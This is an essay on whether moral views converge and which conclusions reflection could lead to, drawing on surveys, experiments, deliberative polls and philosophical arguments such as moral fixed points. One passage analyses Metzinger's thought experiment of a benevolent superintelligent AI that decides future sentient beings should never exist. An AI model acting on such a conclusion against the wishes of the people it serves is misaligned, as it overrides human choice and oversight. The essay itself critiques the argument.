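The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel expected wealth and security to make people value obedience less and tolerance and self-expression more. Their theories, like Hanson's, predict that countries' values will converge only as poorer countries catch up. Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, which supports these theories. But between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, and the gap between their views on homosexuality grew by half.

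A defender of Inglehart and Welzel could say that all countries are going through the same changes but started at different times, so the gap between an early starter and a late one would first widen and then close. Hong Kong did move in the same direction as Canada, and the divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Pakistan is harder to explain this way because it moved in the opposite direction to Australia on obedience.

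Neighbouring countries' values have meanwhile become more alike, and the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the period. This looks more like convergence within several regions than convergence worldwide, though we can't tell from the survey whether neighbours copy each other or respond to the same conditions.

These results weaken Huemer's claim that liberal values have spread almost everywhere, at least for sex, family life and the ending of life. They don't refute it for slavery. The forty questions cover only a small part of morality, and survey designers have little reason to ask about matters that hardly anyone still disputes.

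### Shared themes and different rules

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the range of human cultures, for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where someone who stole openly could win admiration for not being intimidated.

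The count probably exaggerates the agreement a little, because the coders treated the mere phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval. They found approval of fair division in only nine societies, though this may be because few anthropologists wrote about it. Still, none of the 60 societies generally condemned any of the seven behaviors, which would be surprising if moralities could vary without limit.

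Curry and colleagues' findings are compatible with the survey because the two mostly cover different subjects. Homosexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia are not among the seven behaviours. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in a comment published with the study that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that a theory based on cooperation doesn't seem to explain them.

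Societies can also agree on a theme but disagree about the rule. Nearly all the societies in the study respected property, but they differed over who could own what, including whether one person could own another. Saffin and Adam could both have believed in respecting property and still disagreed about whether Adam was property. Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies ranked the themes differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group, while others did the reverse. Some seemed to demand revenge where others cared more about keeping the peace.

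The shared themes therefore put only loose limits on where moral change could lead. A society could honour all seven and still keep slaves, as many did. The theory also predicts that people's priorities will change with the problems they must solve together, so it gives little assurance about descendants whose problems are unlike ours.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

The two copies of Giovanni ended up disagreeing because they considered the same things in a different order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found a small version of this effect among professional philosophers. They used several kinds of moral dilemma, including the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker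 into its path. People who saw Push first were more likely to judge the two acts equally bad, and the order affected philosophers as much as other people.

The order of the cases even affected the principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Either 46% or 62% of philosophers accepted it, depending on the order.

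In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people spent 98 seconds on the first dilemma, while the others spent 49.

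Across all participants, 24% rated the trolley cases Push and Switch as equally bad if they saw Switch first, and 45% did if they saw it second. This order effect was no smaller for philosophers, for people told to reflect, or for those who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. Reflection did make people less likely to rate the two cases as equally bad.

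Wording also affected participants' choices between a safe and a risky plan for dealing with a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky plan when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

Schwitzgebel (2015), replying to two published critiques, argued that judgements this easily swayed might not be stable enough to build philosophical theories on. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects. But the most worrying result, the effect on principles, did not reappear in the larger experiment, where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after one order and 62% after the other.

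The effect is also lopsided. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes only judgements of acts people normally accept, and only immediately after a case they reject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample roughly fits this pattern. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Seeing Push first made people doubt an act they would otherwise have allowed, but seeing Switch first did much less to make them accept an act they found wrong. This is mildly reassuring if the fear is that a clever sequence of examples could lead people to an abhorrent conclusion, though a sequence of two is very short.

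### How far philosophers agree

Philosophers also spend years on these questions, so their long-run agreement may be better evidence than their answers in an experiment. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. They split almost evenly among the three main families of moral theory, with 32% for deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), 31% for consequentialism and 37% for virtue ethics.

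The philosophers surveyed agreed more about particular cases. About 63% would switch the trolley and 13% wouldn't, 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, and 82% thought abortion in the first trimester permissible. This fits the earlier suggestion that people may roughly agree about what to do without agreeing exactly about what is valuable. But the survey mostly reached philosophers at English-speaking universities or working in the same tradition, who tend to have similar political views as well as similar training. Theologians in Lagos might agree with each other just as much in a similar survey but give different answers.

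About 48% of the philosophers leaned towards thinking it permissible to eat meat, and 45% towards vegetarianism or veganism. But *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports wide agreement among philosophers who write about the subject that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. Perhaps studying the arguments changes people's minds, or perhaps people who already care about animals choose to write about them. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning people to study the arguments.

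### Teaching students about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran an experiment in four large philosophy classes in California. About half the students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it for fifty minutes. The rest did the same with an article on charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

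About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a second test, the students received vouchers for a campus restaurant. About a third used them, and in both groups only 10% of those students chose something vegetarian.

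All the teachers who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students and with teachers whose diets varied. Agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%. Half the students also watched a film with footage of factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions.

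The film result suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change opinions. It doesn't show that the argument itself changed them, since students also learn what their classmates and teacher think during a discussion. In the first experiment, agreement ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who taught the class. A film alone may have little effect. Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* describes a randomised trial in which Americans watched a 20-minute documentary about the harms of eating meat. Twelve days later, they had not reduced the amount of animal products they ate.

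The change may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others at Occidental College, where students learned how meat affects the climate and health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then drifted back to roughly where it started by the end of the academic year.

Still, these experiments are direct evidence that ordinary teaching can bring some people closer to one of the five sample verdicts, that farming animals for food is an atrocity. But "unethical" is a much weaker judgment than "an atrocity", and nearly half the students in the second experiment still didn't accept the weaker one.

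The article on charity had no such success. In it, Singer argues that spending money on luxuries is wrong when the money could save a life, which is close to the argument that troubled Giovanni about his suit. Students who studied it were slightly less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid large spending on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up. Both arguments are demanding and come from the same tradition, so it seems hard to predict which conclusions people will accept just from how well the arguments fit their existing beliefs.

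### Talking with people who disagree

A *deliberative poll* gives a representative group of people balanced information and time to discuss it, and surveys them before and after. In September 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with 844 people who only answered the survey questions. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals and moved closer together on 22 of these.

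The largest changes were on immigration. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea grew from 58% to 75%. Both parties moved in the same direction, and they ended up closer together because Republicans moved further. If the two sides had only been drawn towards each other, they would have moved in opposite directions. Something else must have influenced both, perhaps the arguments and facts, or the experience of spending a weekend with strangers from very different backgrounds.

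Discussion did not always bring the parties together. The gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, and on expanding oil and gas production. People's answers to policy questions like these depend on what they think will work as well as on what they value. Someone who learns that refugees commit fewer crimes than they expected may change their answer about refugee policy without changing their values.

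More recent evidence is also mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports on two large online deliberations about virtual worlds and generative AI. In the larger one, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated, and another 6,101 answered the same surveys twice without deliberating. The survey-only group's views moved closer together on 69 of the 71 questions, while the views of those who deliberated moved closer together on 43 and further apart on 28. The paper also cites a review of eighty papers on whether deliberation polarises people, of which roughly half found that it does and half that it doesn't.

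An average can hide people changing places, so they measured this separately. For any two participants, they checked whether the one who was more in favour before the discussion was still more in favour afterwards. If $C$ is the share of pairs that keep their order and $D$ the share that swap, then

$$\tau = C - D, \qquad C + D = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The typical value of $\tau$ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for those who didn't, so about 62% and 65% of pairs of people, respectively, kept their order. Deliberation changed people's order on almost every question, but most of the reordering also happened without it. People often answer the same question differently a few weeks later, whether or not they have heard an argument.

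In a third event, with 617 participants in 116 small groups, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said with how opinions changed. Groups moved towards whatever view their members expressed most, and even people who stayed silent moved that way. The link between what was said and how opinions changed was stronger when speakers justified their views, but new ideas made no detectable difference. The measure of justification included examples and anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason, so this result doesn't show that good reasons drove the change. The comparison was also observational, so people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then expressed their new views in the discussion. If the groups did influence their members, two people who started with the same opinion could end up with different ones because they were assigned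 to different groups.

*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 organised discussions and found that participants reasoned better when group-building activities came first and the process lasted longer. Results from a weekend of discussion may therefore understate how well people can reason together, though better reasoning need not mean closer agreement.

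### What people expect

People seem to think their current values are more permanent than they are. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had changed.

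The comparison relies on memory, and people might exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a separate study that had tested the same adults ten years apart, and the remembered changes were about as large as the measured ones. They had no such check for values. People can also underestimate how much they have changed. In two deliberative events with 135 and 207 participants, people were mostly unaware that their opinions had changed unless the change was drastic.

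People also tend to expect their own views to gain support. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), by Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton, reports six studies in which people on opposite sides of a question each tended to expect this of their own view. The effect appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people thought their view was objectively right. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment, for example, can't both be right about this unless undecided people take sides.

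Together these biases would lead people to imagine a future morality much like their own, with fewer dissenters. Saffin might have expected the same. The biases are a reason to distrust the feeling that the endpoint must be close to present convictions, but they aren't evidence that it is far away, because someone who expects no change underestimates it even if their views change only slightly.

### From a weekend to a thousand years

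The people in these studies had ordinary human minds and very little time to reflect, whereas Carlsmith's imagined copies reflect for a thousand years. The philosophers thought about each case for a minute or two, the students talked for less than an hour, and the voters had a weekend. The World Values Survey covers four decades, but it records what people think, not whether they reasoned their way to it.

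The random-walk model described earlier shows why such a short period reveals little about where people's views will end up. After three steps, two people who drift independently are typically about 2.4 units apart, and two people drawn to a common centre are about 2.2 units apart. No realistic survey could distinguish these cases, although they differ greatly after a hundred steps. Slight early agreement or disagreement is therefore compatible with either pattern.

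The people in these studies also could not copy themselves, remove their fear of death or reduce their sympathy for others. Many of the students who came to condemn factory farming presumably already disliked the thought of animal suffering. The same fifty-minute class might have no effect on someone who had chosen not to be bothered by it.

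## Which conclusions would be abhorrent, and can any be ruled out?

Someone who had removed their sympathy for other people might see nothing wrong with torture. Some philosophers think we can still rule out the worst conclusions, because a view that approved of torture for amusement would not be a moral view. How reassuring this is depends on what we fear, since a future morality could repel people today in quite different ways.

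### Four kinds of repellent conclusion

On any moral view, an act can be a duty, wrong, or optional (neither a duty nor wrong). A future morality could classify an act differently than we do, or it could include values whose appeal we can't see at all.

| Why it repels us | Our view of the act | The future view | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unintelligible | We have none | It matters enormously | Filling space with patterns whose point nobody today can see |
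| It demands too much | Optional | A duty | Giving away everything beyond bare necessities |
| It permits what we forbid | Wrong | Optional | Owning slaves |
| It requires what we forbid | Wrong | A duty | Killing one's brother, as Darwin's bees would |

Strictly, a morality is abhorrent only if it permits or requires something we forbid. The difference between permitting and requiring matters most to dissenters. If a morality permits slavery but doesn't require it, someone who hates slavery can refuse to own slaves. But in Darwin's example of people raised like hive bees, sisters have a duty to kill their brothers, so a sister who refuses does wrong by the standards of her society.

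The view that farming animals for food is an atrocity is one of the views that demand too much. Most people treat eating meat as optional, and this view makes giving it up a duty. It follows from a principle nearly everyone already accepts, that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, if a pig's suffering counts and the benefit of meat is small.

The claim that favouring one's own children is wrong extends the impartiality that people already expect of judges and teachers. It can require acts that we now forbid, not just ones we consider too demanding. Suppose a mother can save either her own child from drowning or two children she has never met. If favouring her child is wrong, she should probably save the other two, but many people today would think she had done something terrible.

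Whether it would be abhorrent for humanity to give way to happier beings depends on how this happened. Asking people to have fewer children and leave more room for their successors would demand a great deal, but giving the successors a duty to kill people who refused would require what we forbid. Many people accept the underlying principle, that more happiness is better than less, as one consideration among others, though Bernard Williams thought humans could side with their own species regardless. The view that sentient life should come to a painless end also requires what we forbid. It extends the common belief that preventing agony is more urgent than adding to pleasure.

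Torture for amusement is different because hardly anyone holds a principle that would justify it. Classical utilitarianism is an exception, since it could justify the torture if the audience were large enough. If the victim's agony counts for minus one million and each spectator's enjoyment for one, a show with more than a million spectators produces a net gain. If nothing else would produce more happiness, the torture would be a duty. Most utilitarians would reply that some kinder entertainment is always available. That is true in practice, but it makes the wrongness of the torture depend on the available alternatives.

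The other four verdicts come from taking a familiar principle further than most people do. Someone could reach them without becoming cruel, or even while becoming kinder.

### Patterns of light

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed future version of himself, whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This future self shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. The patterns compute something present-day humans have no concept of. The future self warily says it's a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. Asked whether the patterns are conscious, the future self says the closest short answer is no.

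Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but his future self tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

The conclusion that the light is better depends on two premises. The first is that whatever a fully informed Carlsmith values is valuable for him. The second is that the process that enlarged his mind informed it rather than just giving it new values. An idealising subjectivist who trusts full information could accept the first premise. The second is hard to check because the present Carlsmith can't follow the explanation.

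One possible test is whether the process would have worked whatever its message was. If a speaker or a flickering image could convince a person of anything, the resulting belief deserves little trust. But people also become attached to whichever home town they grow up in, and few regard this as brainwashing. The test also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as a trap before reading it, then come to believe that it showed them something important and true.

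Someone who believes that only conscious experience has value would have to reject the patterns of light, however cleverly someone argued for them. Other people might accept them as a gamble. The patterns are not cruel, and they would become abhorrent only if making room for the mirrors required destroying puppies or people.

### Eating children

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) depicts a morality that humans can understand quite well and still find horrifying. A human spaceship meets an alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens' word for "good" translates as "to eat children". As Carlsmith notes, they approve of the practice on reflection, and they kept it once they could change it.

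Yudkowsky explains this through the aliens' history. Their ancestors produced far more young than a group could feed, and an adult who spared its own children left less food for everyone else's. Eating one's own children was therefore unselfish. People today can follow the reasoning up to this point, and some human societies killed infants when food was short. But humans can't easily accept the next premise, that eating children remains good when there is plenty to eat. The aliens accept it because they have come to value the act for its own sake, which a being without their instincts would have no obvious reason to do.

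The humans in the story have changed too. They have legalised sex without consent, and the ship's commander finds the old ban quaint. An older character remembers the ban and how strongly their generation felt about it. Yudkowsky gives no real argument for the new ethic, and he plainly expects it to shock readers.

People in a hypothetical society might defend rape with the moral premise that forcing someone into sex is wrong only because of the fear and injury it causes, and the factual premise that they no longer suffer much of either. Someone today could accept the moral premise and still condemn rape in every society that has ever existed, because the factual premise has always been false. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies would reject the moral premise and condemn rape even among people who claimed not to mind it.

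This seems a more realistic route to an abhorrent conclusion than the aliens' instinct, because no one has to adopt a strange new value. A principle that looks harmless now could permit terrible things once people's feelings change, and people who can edit their feelings could make that change themselves.

A third species in the story has abolished pain. It is appalled that human parents let their children suffer, which it believes any decent being would forbid.

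### A benevolent end to sentient life

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described in 2017 a superintelligent AI that knows far more than humans do, including about human minds, and sincerely wants what is best for sentient beings. It concludes that it would be best for future beings never to exist. Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment and not as a forecast. The AI has not malfunctioned, and it reasons roughly as follows:

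1. Preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
2. Conscious lives contain more suffering than the beings who live them will admit, because evolution gave them a powerful bias in favour of existing.
3. A being that never exists misses nothing.
4. So it is better for future beings if they never exist.

The first premise is the most important. Negative utilitarians and some people who think it wrong to have children accept it in a strong form. A classical utilitarian who agreed with the other two premises would tell the AI to create beings whose lives contain enough happiness to outweigh their suffering. Even a negative utilitarian could ask why such a capable AI doesn't abolish suffering and leave everyone alive. The conclusion therefore also requires that no such project could be made safe enough.

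The second premise makes the argument awkward to dispute, because the AI treats a person's statement that they are glad to be alive as a symptom of the bias. But if such statements are biased, they are only weak evidence either way, and the AI would need some independent measure of how those lives feel before concluding that the lives are bad.

The argument also concerns beings who don't exist yet, so by itself it supports only having no more children, which would be an enormous sacrifice for people who want them. Justifying the killing of people who are already alive requires another premise, such as Epicurus's view that death doesn't harm the person who dies. Most people think even a painless death harms its victim, so they could accept the whole argument and still oppose the killing. This doesn't settle whether our horror at the conclusion is evidence against its premises.

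### What can count as a moral belief

None of these scenarios contains an obvious contradiction, so anyone who wants to rule them out needs to show that something else is wrong with them. Philippa Foot made an influential attempt in the late 1950s. She was arguing against philosophers such as R. M. Hare, who held that a principle counts as moral if the person who holds it applies it to everyone alike and lets it override other concerns. On Hare's view, a moral principle could have almost any content.

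Foot argued that there are limits to what can count as a moral belief, just as there are limits to what a person can be proud of. Someone who says he is proud of the sky makes no sense unless he has some odd belief, such as that he made it, because pride requires seeing a thing as one's own and as an achievement or advantage. Nor can anyone sincerely call an act rude without seeing it as disrespectful. Similarly, if someone tells us that it is good to clasp one's hands three times an hour, we don't yet know what they mean. We might understand if they explained that it wards off a disease or honours a god. In Foot's view, a rule about hand-clasping isn't a moral belief without some connection to human good and harm, however earnestly a person follows it.

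Foot's argument works best against unintelligible conclusions. If Carlsmith's future self can't explain how the patterns of light are good for anyone, Foot could deny that its enthusiasm is a moral view. But the argument does little to exclude cruel conclusions, because their defenders can also appeal to someone's good. The aliens' ancestors could have said that eating children saved the group from famine. Metzinger's AI talks only about benefit and harm. Saffin believed that a fixed order of ranks was good for society, and Foot's test doesn't determine how much Adam's good should count.

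### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau set narrower limits in 2014. They argued that certain moral claims, which they called *moral fixed points*, are true because of the concepts they contain. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to kill another person for recreation, to torture people because they have inconvenienced you, and to humiliate people simply for pleasure. Another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and cheap. Their argument runs roughly like this:

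1. Any reasonably complete moral system for beings like us, in a world like ours, must include a wide range of the fixed points.
2. The fixed points have the marks of *conceptual truths*, claims that are true because of the nature of the concepts in them.
3. The best explanation is that they are conceptual truths. It is part of the concept of wrongness that it applies to recreational killing.
4. Anyone who rejects a conceptual truth either lacks one of the concepts, has a poor grasp of it, or fails to recognise what it implies.
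5. So no fully competent moral thinker will reject the fixed points, even after ideal reflection.

The first premise is plausible. Someone who carries the ball in their arms for the whole match is playing a different game, rather than playing football badly. Similarly, a code of conduct that permitted killing, torturing or humiliating people for fun would be so unlike any morality we know that we might well want another word for it.

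The second premise relies on four marks of a moral fixed point: it is necessarily true if it is true at all, it helps determine what counts as morality, denying it bewilders people who understand it, and we can know it just by understanding it. Bewilderment looks like the weakest mark. The Massachusetts legislators of 1697 would probably have found today's acceptance of sex between men bewildering. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can reply that a claim needs more than one mark to count as a fixed point. They also accept that some claims on their list might be mistakes.

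They don't think conceptual truths have to be obvious. Before 1963, many philosophers thought that knowledge was simply justified true belief. That year, Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, and so doesn't seem to know it. Perhaps the concept of knowledge always excluded such cases. If conceptual truths can be missed in this way, that helps explain how intelligent people could reject a fixed point, but it also means that wiser descendants might discover that people today have misunderstood the concept of wrongness.

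Premise 4 has attracted criticism because of *error theorists*, who think that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts and that no such facts exist. They therefore deny that anything is wrong, including recreational killing, though they may detest it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have to say that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, replies that error theorists understand moral concepts perfectly well. They agree with moral realists like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau about what moral claims mean, and disagree only about whether anything in the world makes those claims true. They may have started with ordinary moral intuitions, looked for a theory to support them, and given up only when every theory failed. Philosophers who deny free will or the reality of time reason in the same way.

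Kyriacou defends the fixed points in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* (2017). He thinks error theorists grasp intuitively that torturing children for fun is wrong, but fail to acknowledge it because they hold a theory about what exists. Some of them may have an intellectual vice, such as a stubborn attachment to theories that posit as few kinds of things as possible. Ingram replies in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (2018) that we are very unlikely to find the evidence needed to support such a charge. Kyriacou's distinction between grasping a truth and acknowledging it doesn't depend on the charge of vice, but it weakens the assurance about where reflection leads, because it allows that reflection could lead competent people to stop acknowledging a fixed point.

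### "If anything is wrong"

Evers and Streumer attack the third premise. They point out in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (2016) that a Christian might think it part of the concept of God that God rewards benevolence. That can't make it a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because God might not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. They say the same about wrongness. Let $S(x)$ mean that $x$ is a case of recreational killing and $W(x)$ that $x$ is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think our concepts guarantee

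$$\forall x\,(S(x)\rightarrow W(x)).$$

Evers and Streumer think they guarantee at most

$$\exists y\,W(y)\rightarrow \forall x\,(S(x)\rightarrow W(x)).$$

The second formula says that if anything is wrong, recreational killing is. Error theorists can accept this, since they think nothing is wrong.

Evers and Streumer consider two replies. One is that nobody needs to add "if anything is a bachelor" before saying that unmarried men are bachelors, so nobody should need to add "if anything is wrong" before saying that recreational killing is wrong. They answer that being a bachelor and being an unmarried man are the same thing, so nothing further has to be true for an unmarried man to be a bachelor. For a recreational killing to be wrong, however, wrongness must also exist.

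The other reply is that once there is a recreational killing, the concept of wrongness applies to it without any further fact about the world. Evers and Streumer answer with an imaginary *anti-moralist*, who lacks our concept of wrongness but has a rival one, anti-wrongness. The anti-moralist avoids anti-wrong acts and blames people who commit them. It is part of this concept that stopping a recreational killing is anti-wrong. If our concept applies without any further fact, the rival concept presumably does too, and both sides have their own conceptual truths. We can call the anti-moralist irrational, but the anti-moralist has a matching word for us. Many realists would favor our concept on the grounds that wrongness is a real property and anti-wrongness isn't. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give up that answer if they say that wrongness requires only the concept and the killing.

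The objection seems to succeed against the claim that concepts alone make recreational killing wrong. But if the weaker formula is a conceptual truth, a society still can't condemn theft and lying while seeing nothing wrong with killing for sport. It could accept such killing only if it thought that nothing was wrong, or used some other concept in place of wrongness.

### Excluding a conclusion or renaming it

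The anti-moralist resembles what people fear about the distant future. Suppose our descendants stop using the concept of wrongness, guide their lives by anti-wrongness instead, and kill people. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could correctly say that these descendants no longer have a morality, but that would not help the victims.

The aliens in Yudkowsky's story raise the same problem. If their word for "good" means "to eat children", they don't disagree with humans about what is morally good, because they aren't talking about it. But the two species still disagree about what to do with the children. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau similarly suggest that people who admire cruelty may be using words like "good" in a non-moral sense, in which case the dispute is about what there is most reason to do.

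Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, proposes that a principle is moral only if it belongs to a system that includes almost all of certain fixed points. This definition rules out a moral system that abandons most of those points, but people could still abandon morality altogether.

The exclusion would mean more if every rational being had to care about morality. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave open whether they do, and David Killoren objected that their fixed points give nobody a reason to care. Kyriacou (2019), in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the ‘Why Be Moral?’ Question*, replies that if the fixed points exist, they necessarily matter to rational agents, and that only a failure of rationality makes them seem not to matter. If Kyriacou is right, idealised reflection can't lead a fully rational person to stop caring about torture. But this is a claim about rationality,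 much like Korsgaard's, and the ideally coherent Caligula is a possible counterexample, since he might understand perfectly what "wrong" means and not care whether he does wrong.

Conceptual truths constrain social adaptation even less. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think bias, prejudice and a limited imagination can stop people from recognising a fixed point, and any of these can spread through a whole society. Their argument implies that such a society would be mistaken, but it doesn't show that one couldn't exist or last.

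### How far the fixed points reach

Even if the argument succeeds, the fixed points are weaker than they sound, because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call the acts on their list *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral objection to them that other considerations might outweigh. A utilitarian can agree that hurting the victim counts against the torture show and still say that the pleasure of several million spectators counts for more.

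Many of the fixed points also contain a word such as "simply" or "just". One is that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on people simply because of how they look. Saffin could have accepted this and still defended slavery, because he thought God's plan gave him a further reason for it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau themselves mention Hermann Göring, who cited his love for his people to justify the slaughter he ordered. Few people who commit atrocities think they are doing it just for fun, so someone could accept every fixed point as worded and still approve of much of the worst that people have done.

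The fixed points also apply only to beings like us, by which Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mean beings who are mortal and embodied, feel pain and pleasure, can be friends, and have some empathy. An upload that could restore itself from a backup would not be mortal in the ordinary way, and a designed mind might have no empathy. The argument doesn't establish what the morality of such beings must contain, though it also doesn't imply that they may do as they like.

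Of the sample verdicts, the fixed points apply most clearly to the claim that torture for amusement is permissible. They rule out the version on which nothing counts against such torture, at least as a moral view for beings like us, but not the utilitarian version on which it is permissible if a large enough audience enjoys it.

The fixed points leave the other four verdicts open. Those about killing and torture concern people, so they don't settle whether animal farming is wrong. The list includes no fixed point that parents may favour their own children. One fixed point is that it is wrong to kill many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire, but someone who wanted to end all suffering, or to replace humanity with far happier beings, would not be acting on a mild desire.

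## Telling moral improvement from mere change

Our descendants might come to believe that humanity should give way to happier beings. The fixed points don't rule this view out, so it might be a terrible mistake or a truth that people today have failed to see. Our descendants would probably call the change progress. To judge whether they were right, we would need some sign of improvement besides their satisfaction with the result.

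### Approval from the far end

People who change their moral views judge the change by values they acquired in the process. Someone who becomes convinced that only pleasure matters will usually believe that whatever convinced them taught them something. They would probably believe this whether they had learned something or merely changed, so their approval is weak evidence of moral improvement.

Let $A$ mean that a group approves of its own moral change, $I$ that the change was an improvement and $D$ that it was drift. Then

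$$\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(D\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid I)}{P(A\mid D)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose 99% of groups approve of the change after an improvement and 95% after drift. Approval multiplies the odds of improvement by only $0.99/0.95\approx1.04$, so someone who thought improvement and drift equally likely should raise the chance of improvement from 50% to 51%. Regret would be stronger evidence of drift. It is five times as common after drift as after improvement, so it would lower the chance of improvement from 50% to about 17%.

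The same reasoning applies to the belief that morality has improved since 1700. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread in one large wave that could easily have carried different values instead. If Germany had won World War II, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people would still look back and see progress.

People may also overlook changes for the worse, because anyone who points one out has to defend a view that has become unpopular. Forethought gives the example of total utilitarians, who think it good to create more happy lives and might see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live in the United States. Few people today would consider small families a moral failure.

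None of this shows that morality hasn't improved. Saffin's satisfaction with his own views was no better as evidence than ours is.

### Whether slavery had to end

Historians disagree about how easily slavery might have survived, and so about how easily people today might have grown up approving of it. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits. The New York Review of Books reports that the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's ban on its own slave trade an act of "econocide".

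Christopher Leslie Brown offered another explanation of British abolition in *Moral Capital* (2006). Many Britons already disliked slavery but did nothing about it. Slavery became a political issue when the American colonists quarrelled with Britain, because the colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade and the British blamed American planters. After the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show one's virtue, and people who owned no slaves gave up little by doing so. Campaigners organised in London in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

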